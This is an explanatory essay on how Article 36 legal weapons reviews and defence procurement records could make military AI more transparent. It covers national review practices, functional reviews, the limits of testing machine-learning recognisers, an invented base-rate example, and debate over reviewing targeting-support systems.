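# Legal weapons reviews and defence procurement as sources of transparency about military AI

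## What weapons reviews and defence procurement are, and what transparency means here

A weapons review is a state's own assessment of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Procurement, usually called acquisition in the United States, is how a defence ministry specifies, buys, tests and accepts equipment, software and services. A ministry that wants a new weapon or means of warfare normally has to go through both, and both produce records such as legal opinions, requirements, tenders, contracts, test reports and audits.

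Those records matter more for military AI than for most equipment. Military AI is AI that armed forces use to plan or conduct operations, as opposed to office or logistics software. It includes autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without a human intervening, and decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action to people but do not release weapons. An analyst can learn a lot about a tank from a good photograph, but a photograph of a drone will not show whether it chooses its own targets or how often its software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. That information is in test data and legal files, and the state that holds them largely decides who can read them.

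### The duty to review new weapons

The legal duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol contains many of the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. Article 36 requires each party to the Protocol to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the Protocol, or any other international law that binds that party, "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts something new of this kind. "Means" are roughly the tools of war and "methods" the ways of using them. The drafters did not define either term or the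 word "new", and states still argue over which software the duty covers.

Study, development, acquisition and adoption each trigger the duty to review at a different point. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads "study" broadly. It includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, and it covers a surveillance tool designed for the police once the state sees a military use for it. A review at this stage can be light, but it should become more thorough during development. Acquisition applies to states that buy weapons rather than build them. The buyer must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. The United Kingdom, for example, reviews equipment that a foreign army already uses. Adoption is the last stage before a weapon enters service, and the review may be quick if the weapon has already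 passed an earlier one.

The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a reviewer can approve a weapon with restrictions, as well as approve or reject it outright. Poison is unlawful in all circumstances, so a reviewer must reject it. Incendiary weapons, on Buchan's reading, may lawfully be used to burn vehicles and structures but not people, so a reviewer would approve an autonomous one only with that restriction. Buchan also imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Whether its use is lawful depends on those conditions, so the reviewer has to tell commanders about them. The review covers only a weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost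 any weapon, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law.

### States outside the Protocol

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol. Jevglevskaja counted 174 of them in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021). The twenty-two states outside it included the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The United States and Israel both use military AI heavily, so it matters whether they have the same duty under customary law. Customary law is unwritten law that forms when states consistently follow a practice and believe that the law requires it.

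The case for a customary duty to review new weapons starts from the ban on using illegal ones. Lawand (2006), in the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, reasons that a state must therefore find out whether its new weapons are illegal. She concludes that the requirement "arguably" applies to every state, and notes that Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, makes the stronger claim that Article 36 "is not new law" and merely codifies the customary duty to carry out obligations in good faith.

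State practice provides weaker support for a customary duty to review weapons. Nearly every state is party to the treaty, so there is little practice outside it from which custom could develop, a difficulty lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Courts have sometimes overcome this by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and Buchan adds that the argument is stronger where successive treaties repeat a rule. He cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a forerunner of Article 36, but it is a weak precedent. In the passage Lawand quotes, the signatories reserve the right to reach an understanding later about future inventions, which is much less than a duty on each state to review its own. Most parties also appear not to do what the treaty requires, so membership is poor evidence of their conduct. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty states with a review process, and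 Buchan cites an estimate of fewer than twenty.

The behaviour of non-parties counts for most because no treaty obliges them to review their weapons. Buchan knows of only two that do, Israel and the United States, and neither accepts that it has a legal duty to do so. Israel has called reviews the best way to keep its weapons lawful, without describing Article 36 as customary law. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy, through the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force or their delegates. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) quotes the US reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which said that the country regards reviews as a best practice that customary law does not require.

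Buchan thinks a narrower duty still exists. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, and he argues that no state can do so without checking a weapon before fielding it. On this view, a non-party would have to conduct only one review, shortly before use and against IHL alone, whereas Article 36 requires reviews from the study stage onwards and against all the international law that binds the state. The evidence seems to support no broader duty than this. A customary duty to review would not require states to tell anyone about their reviews, so the dispute has limited bearing on openness. Lawand finds only one disclosure rule in the Protocol, Article 84, which requires parties to share their review procedures with one another. They need not disclose the findings to anyone, and the United States, as a non-party, need not share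 even its procedures under that rule.

### The procurement cycle and the place of the legal review

Far less international law governs procurement. The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) requires its parties to base public purchasing on transparency, competition and objective criteria, but it is meant to prevent bribery, not to regulate how weapons behave. Most procurement rules are national and vary widely. In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) nonetheless identify six phases in a typical procurement cycle. The table shows these phases alongside the points at which Lawand's guide recommends a legal review.

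| Phase (Goussac and Boulanin) | What the ministry does | Legal review (following Lawand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | Identifies a gap in what its forces can do | Begins once the state studies a particular weapon or concept |
| 2. Specification of technical requirements | Turns the need into requirements it can test and write into a contract | Continues as the design takes shape |
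| 3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders | Looks at the market and invites offers | For a ready-made weapon, examines the candidates with data from the sellers |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Compares offers and chooses | For a ready-made weapon, ends before the ministry signs |
| 5. Contract and delivery management | Oversees the supplier's work, tests and accepts the product | For a weapon developed to order, follows the prototypes and trials and ends before the production contract |
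| 6. Review | Closes the cycle | Starts again if new evidence about performance or effects appears |

Despite its name, the sixth phase is a stage of purchasing, not the legal review. A ministry that left its legal assessment until then would already own the weapon. Lawand's practical reason for starting early is that procurement can take years, and a state that discovers a legal problem late may have spent heavily on a weapon it cannot use. Norway's directive normally places the review in the concept phase, while the US Department of Defense's instruction requires it before the first production contract. The reviewer also depends on the officials who develop or buy the weapon for its technical description and trial results, so information missing from the procurement file is likely to be missing from the legal opinion too.

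The phases in the table are less distinct in practice, especially for AI. Ministries designed these procedures for hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that product timelines in their sector run to weeks or months. Suppliers retrain and update their models after delivery, so the phases overlap and repeat. The United Kingdom made this approach official in its 2024 procurement model, under which programmes are meant to field a minimum version quickly and then improve it, within three years for digital projects and five for equipment. Ukraine has gone further with Brave1, a state-run marketplace where military units choose directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Brave1 products reportedly go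 through a legal and ethical review, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how that review works.

A defence ministry may buy AI as part of a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software for use across many systems. A contract for a vehicle does not have to mention the software that steers it.

### What counts as transparency

People use "transparency" to mean different things when they discuss military AI. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, found that some governments mean disclosing how they test and evaluate their systems, while others mean that their own commanders understand what the software does. She distinguishes the "internal transparency" that a military's own operators need from the "external transparency" that outsiders want. A ministry could achieve either without the other, for example by publishing every test result for a neural network whose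 workings nobody can explain, or by classifying a targeting program simple enough to explain on one page. Legal reviews and procurement records are mostly relevant to external transparency.

Suppose a ministry has bought a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. Its software recognises armoured vehicles. A member of parliament asks whether the weapon is lawful, and the minister replies that it passed legal review.

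The minister has disclosed only that a review exists and that the munition passed. A fuller answer could describe the procedure, including who did the review, at what stage, and whether they could have stopped the purchase. It could set out the standards, meaning the legal rules the reviewers applied and the rate of mistaken identification they were willing to accept. It could include the evidence, such as where the trials took place, against what decoys, and whether the ministry or the manufacturer ran them. It could also give the full result, since "passed" could mean either unconditional approval or approval for use only in open desert. The word would also be accurate if the lawyers had examined last year's software and the army now flies this year's.

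A minister's statement in parliament reaches voters, allies and adversaries together. The details could go to a smaller audience, such as a committee in closed session, a state auditor or a partner government considering buying the same munition. Ministries have good reason to be cautious. Marijan notes that too much detail about how a system works can show an enemy how to corrupt its data or interfere with it. Buchan accepts that national security can justify keeping reviews secret, but reports that this secrecy creates doubt about whether states review their weapons rigorously, or at all. Much of the argument about disclosure arises because a government cannot publish information for its citizens without also revealing it to its rivals.

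Disclosure means giving information to someone outside the body that produced it, while verification means establishing independently whether that information is true. The member of parliament has received a disclosure but can verify none of it. If the ministry gave her the whole legal opinion, she would know much more, but she would still be taking the ministry's word for the trial results in it. To test those results, she would need the raw data and someone competent to analyse it, or a trial that the ministry did not control.

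Ministries face the same problem with their suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin warn that "demanding assurances is not the same as independently verifying them", and advise procurement authorities to have their own technical experts or hire trusted outside evaluators. Outsiders rely in turn on the ministry, so if it never tested the manufacturer's accuracy figures, even an honest minister is passing on a sales claim. Marijan doubts that states will let outsiders audit their military AI in any depth, and expects such evaluation to stay mostly internal. An unsupported statement that a system passed review also gives a sceptic little assurance, because a government that had done a careless review could say the same.

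### Why anyone wants to know

Legislators need transparency for democratic oversight. They approve the money and answer to the public for what the armed forces do with it, so they need to know what the ministry bought and whether it works. Other states and humanitarian organisations also have a stake in whether weapons comply with the law. Lawand lists every state's duty to ensure respect for IHL as one of the grounds for disclosing a review, and she gives it particular weight where the reviewers have found that using the weapon would be unlawful. Disclosure could then warn another government that is about to buy the same weapon.

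Rival states have a security interest in transparency, because a general staff that knows nothing about its neighbour's autonomous systems may assume the worst of them or mistake a malfunction for an attack. States have sometimes reduced such risks through confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps such as exchanging information or observing tests. Marijan cites one precedent from nuclear weapons, where some governments have disclosed how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they have. Goussac and Boulanin count legal reviews among such measures, though a review can hardly reassure a neighbour who has learned nothing about it. Marijan also cautions that powerful states practise transparency for their own strategic purposes, so those receiving the information have good reason to ask what a government has left out.

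These audiences do not all need the same documents. The member of parliament might be satisfied by the full legal opinion and an auditor's report on the trials. A neighbouring army would probably care less about the legal reasoning than about what the munition does when it loses its radio link near the border, which is the sort of detail a ministry is least willing to disclose.

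## How a weapons review of an AI system works and what record it leaves

The minister's answer that the loitering munition had passed legal review summarised a file of documents. States that conduct reviews tend to compile these files in a similar order. Officials describe the system and how they mean to use it. Lawyers check it against the treaties that ban particular weapons, then against the general rules on injury and indiscriminate effect, and sometimes against the rules on targeting. They may set conditions on its use, and someone signs the result. Article 36 prescribes no method, so the documents' names vary, and some states skip steps that others consider essential.

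The file can also be very short. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), British military lawyers write a "non-review" when they conclude that a piece of equipment, such as a new tactical radio, needs no review, and they keep this document as a government record. A collection of non-reviews would show outsiders which software the lawyers had decided not to review.

### The description of the system

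The people who want the weapon normally start the review process. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their governments' answers to a questionnaire. In Belgium, whoever runs a weapons programme must notify the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible and hand over all the available information. German reviewers normally receive a complete technical description of the weapon, which covers its intended use, actual effects, reliability and any risks that remain when troops use it as intended. They also receive information on its environmental effects and, where relevant, medical opinions on its effects on the human body.

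*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) lists the concept of use as a separate document, because a technical description alone would not tell the lawyers how the army plans to use the loitering munition. The concept of use would name the types of vehicle to attack, the terrain, how long the munition may circle, and whether an operator has to approve each attack. The operator's role is probably the most valuable of these facts for an outsider, because the same recognition software could propose a target to a person or trigger an attack on its own.

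Boulanin wants the tests to establish that a trained operator can understand the system, see what it is doing and override it. Even then, an operator's approval may be a weak safeguard, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for contrary evidence, known as automation bias. An outsider would therefore also want to know how long operators have to decide and what they see on the screen.

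Lawyers can misunderstand the engineering. In the UK, the reviewer sends a draft to the procurement team, mainly to confirm that the technical description is correct and complete. This should catch mistakes, although the team checking the description is also buying the weapon.

### Bans, injuries and indiscriminate effects

The lawyers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts the weapon. Norwegian reviewers, for example, check whether it is a cluster munition, expanding ammunition, an anti-personnel mine or a chemical weapon. For a loitering munition, the answer will depend on the warhead and hardly at all on the software, because no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such.

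This part of the legal opinion shows which rules the state considers binding. Reviewers in Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also consider likely changes in the law, while Belgian reviewers do not. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons might therefore learn from a Norwegian or British opinion what restrictions that state's lawyers expected.

If no specific ban applies, the lawyers turn to the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to combatants beyond what the military purpose justifies. The evidence is mostly medical. In the ICRC guide, Lawand lists the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate and any disability specific to the weapon's design. AI makes little difference to this test, since a warhead causes the same injury whether a soldier or a program chose the target. It also makes little difference to the rule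 against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

Software matters far more under the rule against indiscriminate weapons. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Lawand asks for the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates and the area the weapon covers. These figures would be among the most useful in the file to an outsider, who could infer little about them from the fact that a weapon passed. A weapon fails only if it is indiscriminate by nature, so a target-recognition system that confuses buses with troop carriers in a city could pass because it works well in an empty desert.

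As of 2017, Dutch legal reviewers did not usually consider a weapon's reliability, because the procurement process already examined it, though they could take it into account if they had the data. Someone who obtained a Dutch legal opinion on an AI system might therefore have to look for its failure rate in the procurement records.

Some lawyers add a test based on the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties and protects people in cases those treaties do not cover. It refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Boulanin quotes Human Rights Watch, which argues that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable on this ground. Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. If the clause is a separate test, a weapon that chose human targets by itself might fail it however accurate the weapon was. Testing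 the weapon could not settle whether it failed, so an outsider would want to know whether the reviewers had applied the clause.

### The rules on targeting

Many reviews have traditionally stopped at this point. Damian Copeland, who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, explains why in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers decided whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and left commanders to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in each attack. That division works for a rifle, which doesn't influence whom a soldier shoots, but it works less well when software does part of the targeting, because the lawfulness of an attack then depends largely on how well the software functions.

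Copeland proposes an additional "functional review" of the software. For the loitering munition, the lawyers would identify the rule that governs the function, which is distinction, and decide what standard of performance would satisfy it. They would specify where the army intends to use the munition and obtain the performance data. Testers would test it in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. The tests might show that it can recognise vehicles well enough in one setting but not in another. The lawyers would assess the remaining legal risk, decide how much human control the munition needs and confirm who is responsible for its use. Australia has added this step to its guide for reviewers, and in March 2024 Copeland expected a trial to run over the following 12 to 24 months.

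A functional review would leave a stated standard, a set of scenarios with results, and a legal risk analysis. Outsiders need the standard most, because neither Article 36 nor the targeting rules set a required success rate. Boulanin points out that a trial might find that a weapon recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. He thinks reviewers can only decide case by case what is good enough, depending on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. Two competent legal teams could disagree about the same trial, and outsiders could not tell how strict either had been without seeing the figure it required.

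Recognition trials also cannot show whether an attack would be proportionate, because a commander cannot judge that without knowing the target and who is near it. Reviewers can reduce the risk of a disproportionate attack in advance only by limiting where, when and against what the army uses the weapon.

### Conditions, decisions and signatures

When reviewers approve a weapon with restrictions, Lawand advises writing the restrictions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Reviewers can also require changes to the weapon before approving it. By 2017 Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons without conditions. Their conditions bind all the armed forces through operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence. For weapons with automated targeting, Boulanin suggests limiting the weapon's operating time, environment and types of target.

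A conditional approval should therefore appear in at least two documents, the legal opinion and the instruction to the troops. An auditor with access to both could check whether the restriction reached the people who need to follow it. Boulanin recommends keeping a written record of the review so that nobody ignores its restrictions.

Who signs a review shows how much authority the lawyers had. The table summarises the arrangements that Boulanin and Verbruggen described in 2017 and includes the UK ministry's own account of who signs.

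| State | Who conducts the review | What effect the result has |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A six-member commission of legal, military, technical and medical staff | Advises the Chief of Defence; not binding, but usually followed |
| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry | Binding as a legal assessment unless overruled; the purchase also depends on political, military and financial factors |
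| Netherlands | A working group, then an advisory commission | The Minister of Defence decides, and the decision binds the armed forces |
| New Zealand | The Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding; no weapon enters service without passing |
| Norway | A committee under the Chief of Defence | Advisory; the minister or the Chief of Defence may set it aside |
| Sweden | An independent delegation chosen by the government | Advisory; the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government |
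| Switzerland | The defence ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section | The final purchase decision requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre | Written legal advice, signed by two lawyers |
| United States | Authorised lawyers, mainly in the service acquiring the weapon | A legal opinion required before acquisition |

A favourable opinion does not oblige a ministry to buy anything. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), describe the review as legal advice that officials consider alongside technical, operational, policy and ethical advice. But Goussac and Liivoja think the legal advice should override the rest if the lawyers conclude that normal use would be unlawful.

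National practices can make the record misleading. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service early if they are likely to reject a weapon, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A low number of formal rejections may reflect these warnings rather than lenient lawyers. In the UK, lawyers may review urgently needed equipment orally and write full advice later, so there may be no document at first.

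In British reviews, the lawyers require all the relevant documents, including live firing results and computer modelling, and list them in footnotes to their advice. These footnotes may be the most useful part of any review file, because someone who saw nothing else would still know which trials the lawyers had relied on, and an auditor could ask for each report by name.

### What machine learning changes

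Lawyers can learn a lot about an artillery shell from its design. If its fragments travel far, for instance, it will be hard to use lawfully near a crowd. Programmers do not write the rules for image-recognition software built by machine learning; training adjusts the software until it sorts example images correctly. Reading the resulting code would not reveal what the software might mistake for a tank, so lawyers have to rely on measurements of how it performs.

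Buchan gives four reasons why even good measurements may mislead reviewers. Developers cannot always explain a neural network's results, so an excellent record of distinguishing combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete, artificial or biased, which could make the system behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that keeps learning after delivery may develop behaviour that nobody tested. An enemy can also reprogram the software or alter an object's appearance, for example so that the system classifies a school bus as a military transport.

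Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy the lawyers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the lawyers may have to limit the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and prohibit it if those limits are impossible or inadequate. Predictability seems the most important of the three for a legal review, since a review under Article 36 has to establish what would happen in normal use. An explanation helps mainly by giving the lawyers reason to believe that results from the trial site will hold elsewhere.

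Producing the measurements is difficult and expensive. Boulanin recommends testing the sensors and the software separately, then testing the whole system, and sometimes checking how it behaves when satellites or radars it depends on stop working. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had found a reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomy. Ten years later, Goussac and Liivoja still described the performance of military AI as difficult to evaluate.

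Suppliers hold much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note that a company may have extensive performance data from developing a system, but that contracts and proprietary claims can keep the data from reviewers. Swedish reviewers work from the documents of the authority that wants the weapon, and can ask for more if the tests do not meet scientific criteria. Dutch reviewers can request tests from the manufacturer, the armed service or a research institute. US officials often attend trials, particularly when a company is developing the weapon. An outsider would want to know who ran a trial as well as its results.

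The results apply only to the version tested. Retraining the recogniser on new images could make it better at identifying one kind of vehicle and worse at identifying another, so a single review before purchase is not enough. Under the British procedure, reviews already take place when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the weapon enters service. Australian Department of Defence rules require staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point. For autonomous weapons, Copeland suggests advising the designers at the start, deciding on lawfulness before use, and monitoring the weapon throughout its service. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change to the weapon or the law.

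*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that government officials and other experts from eight states discussed the review "as a process" and "as an outcome" in Sydney in April 2024. If lawyers review a system repeatedly, the record is a series of dated opinions on different versions of the software, so people outside the ministry need to know which version a minister means when saying that the system "passed".

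### Whether a review can guide commanders

Buchan mainly argues that a review should also help commanders use AI lawfully. In his example of a driverless gun vehicle, the reviewer would give commanders a checklist of conditions, such as speed and weather, to consider before sending it out.

His harder example is *Where's Daddy?*, a system that Israel has used to track suspected members of armed groups to their homes, where strikes are more likely to succeed. Attacking people at home endangers anyone else there. Buchan thinks a review must warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require them to estimate it carefully before each attack. It should also make them consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a more precise or less destructive munition. He argues that such guidance would protect civilians and reduce the risk that the state or its soldiers break the law.

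The wording of Article 36 supports him, since a reviewer who must identify the circumstances in which a weapon would be unlawful already has most of the material for a checklist. Lawand's advice to put restrictions into the rules of engagement also supports him, as does the Australian guide that Buchan quotes, which lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to "employment considerations". Dutch practice goes further, because the conditions are binding.

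Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a US lawyer reviewing a weapon generally cannot, acting alone, attach conditions to its use. Rules of engagement are set in a separate procedure, sometimes with advice from different lawyers, although the reviewer may recommend training or particular rules. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that describes at least two stages, an evaluation of the new weapon and a later review of each operation that uses it. However, Boulanin's earlier account lists approval with conditions among the possible US outcomes, so the two procedures may be less separate in practice.

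The American system still has to get the same information to commanders, even if someone other than the reviewer supplies it. A lawyer advising on an operation may know the village and the target well but never have seen the trial results. Buchan is therefore persuasive about what commanders need to know, but less persuasive that they must get it from the review itself.

A more serious difficulty is that commanders may not be able to tell whether the conditions on a checklist hold. They can see rain and control a vehicle's speed, but they cannot easily see whether the trucks in a particular valley differ from those in the training images, and such a difference might affect the recogniser more than rain does. Reviewers can warn only about failures that testers have found or anticipated, and Buchan's own account of unpredictable AI suggests that testers will miss some.

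Commanders also need test results in a form they can use. A trial report usually gives the software's performance on vehicles whose identity the testers already know, but a commander needs to know how likely it is that a vehicle the software has flagged is military.

### An invented example: one recogniser in two places

Suppose the loitering munition's recogniser finds 92% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones as military. The army uses it on a busy road, where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, and in an area near the front, where 200 of every 1,000 are. These figures and places are invented. The table shows average results, so some vehicle counts are fractions.

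| Per 1,000 vehicles | Busy road | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 800 |
| Military vehicles flagged (92%) | 18.4 | 184 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (1%) | 9.8 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 65% | 96% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98.9% | 97.6% |

The share of alerts that are correct is the number of military vehicles flagged divided by the total number of vehicles flagged. On the busy road that is 18.4 divided by 28.2, or about 65%, so roughly one alert in three is for a civilian vehicle. Near the front it is 184 divided by 192, or about 96%. The same software produces different results because the base rate, the proportion of vehicles that are military, is different. Where almost all the vehicles are civilian, even a 1% error rate produces many false alerts relative to true ones.

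The last row shows how badly a single accuracy figure can mislead. The recogniser's accuracy is higher on the busy road, even though its alerts there are much less reliable, because accuracy also counts the hundreds of civilian cars it correctly ignores. A ministry could truthfully report 99% accuracy for a system whose alerts are wrong a third of the time.

If the army attacked every flagged vehicle, it would hit about ten civilian vehicles per thousand on the road and eight near the front, but it would destroy only a tenth as many military vehicles on the road. A reviewer would therefore have reason to treat the two uses differently, perhaps by letting the munition attack unaided near the front but requiring an operator to identify each vehicle independently on the road.

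A reviewer could also turn the calculation into a condition of use. If the army wanted at least nine in ten alerts to be right, about 9% of the vehicles in the area would have to be military. International law sets no such threshold, and the commander would need intelligence about the traffic to apply it. The condition also depends on the 1% error rate. If rain raised that rate to 3%, only about 38% of alerts on the busy road would be right, and about 88% near the front. It also matters how many trials the testers ran to arrive at the 1%.

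A useful disclosure would therefore give the conditions of use as well as an accuracy figure. It would report the two error rates separately, with the software version and test environment for each. It would also cover where forces may use the system, roughly what mix of military and civilian vehicles they expect there, and whether a person must confirm each target.

Some of this information would help an enemy, who would like to know how often the munition misses a military vehicle and might move into towns on learning that the lawyers had approved it only for open country. The 1% rate at which the munition flags civilian vehicles is probably less sensitive, and it is informative even without the detection rate. From that 1% and the expected traffic alone, an outsider could calculate that at most 67% of alerts on the busy road would be right, even if the recogniser found every military vehicle.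 Without the traffic figures, the outsider could not tell whether the maximum was 67% or the 96% that applies near the front.

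## Which AI systems are reviewed and which are not

A loitering munition carries a warhead, so any state that reviews its weapons would review it. Much military AI has no warhead and could go unreviewed. Software that proposes buildings for an air force to bomb may affect far more people than one munition, but a ministry could buy it as an analysis tool without a legal review. Legislators would then have no legal opinion to request.

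### Weapons, means and methods

Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a state must decide whether a piece of software is any of these. Buchan starts from the Protocol's definition of an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. A weapon is an instrument that can carry out attacks, including anything that physically harms people or property in its normal or expected use. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count certain cyber operations that disable computer networks as attacks, so on their view software alone can be a weapon.

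States usually review the whole weapon system, including every "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have explained that reviewers examining a missile should also consider a targeting sensor that forms a critical part of the missile system. Buchan applies similar reasoning to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system that detects incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and fires interceptors. He treats all of it as one weapon system because the chain from identifying a target to engaging it is unbroken.

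A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Buchan adopts Boulanin and Verbruggen's test, under which a surveillance system counts if it collects and processes information that forces use in targeting. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

A method of warfare is the general way forces use a weapon or means, as opposed to the tactics of a particular unit. Buchan's examples include high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones. A state might therefore have to review swarm attacks even if its lawyers have already approved the individual drone.

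The table applies these tests to four kinds of system.

| System | Weapon, or part of one? | Means of warfare? | Method of warfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that selects its own targets | Yes | No need to decide | Yes, if forces use it in swarms |
| Software that recommends targets | Only if it is integral to a weapon | Yes, on Buchan's reading | Possibly, if forces organise their targeting around it |
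| General-purpose language model used by analysts | Not in ordinary office use | Only where its output feeds into targeting | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Sensor network that feeds weapons | Yes, for sensors critical to an attack | Yes, if forces use the data in targeting | Possibly, if it changes how forces attack |

The difference between a weapon and a means of warfare matters in the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes counted a component as part of the weapon system only if it had "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. Target-recommendation software has no such effect. A party to the Protocol that shared Buchan's reading would have to review the software, while the United States could buy the same product without a review and still follow its own policy.

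The language model is the hardest of the four to classify because analysts can use it for so many tasks. An analyst who asks it to translate a newspaper is not using a means of warfare. If she asks it to summarise intercepted messages, and the summary goes into a file proposing a building for attack, Buchan's test would probably cover that use. The use can change in this way without anyone buying or installing anything, so the procurement steps that normally bring in lawyers may never happen. A ministry would have to review particular uses of the model, perhaps allowing translation but barring its use for target nominations until lawyers had reviewed that use.

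In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a much broader test for US security policy, including export controls. They would treat an AI system as weaponised if it had the immediate capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, whatever its developer intended. A language model that could write attacks on previously unknown software flaws would qualify even if analysts used it only for translation. That is too broad for Article 36, which is concerned with normal or expected use. But their evidence is a good argument against using model size to decide what needs review, because Ukraine's armed forces deploy models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware.

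### The dispute over decision-support systems

Israel's Lavender system combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Analysts check its suggestions, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and other staff plan the attack. A similar system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Buchan considers both systems means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces, even though people make the final decision.

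The practical reason to review targeting software is that a bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still hit the wrong house if the software chose the wrong target. A review of the bomb would not reveal this problem. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) say that these systems have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation. They write for Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. If they are right, the human check is weaker than the formal procedure suggests, so the quality of the software's recommendations matters more.

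Governments that do not want to review decision-support systems have some reasonable arguments. In the past, lawyers often used "means" as another word for weapons, so the broad reading of the term is fairly recent. A commander and a legal adviser can still reject a bad recommendation. The broad reading also has no obvious limit, since weather forecasts and spreadsheets can make a force more effective too. Armed forces have used software for decades without much concern about its legality, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja acknowledge in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

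A more technical objection is that the law regulates attacks and a recommendation is not one, so a reviewer might struggle to name a rule that a list of suggested targets could break. But the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and a commander who relies on Lavender is using it for part of that verification. Reviewers could therefore ask how often its suggestions are wrong and whether analysts have the time and information to notice the errors.

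Goussac and Liivoja suggest avoiding most of the argument over labels by asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. This test would apply even to systems that don't fit neatly into any of the three categories, such as an AI-enabled surveillance vessel. It seems the most sensible approach for software that names or ranks targets, and it wouldn't require reviews of weather forecasting. But it is a recommendation about good practice, and a government that reads "means" narrowly could decline to follow it.

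A review would not satisfy everyone who worries about these systems. Guyot and Moyes want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new rules exist, and to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. Lawyers conducting a review can apply only the law that binds their state, so they could approve a system that Guyot and Moyes think nobody should use.

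### The characterisation that states agreed in 2026

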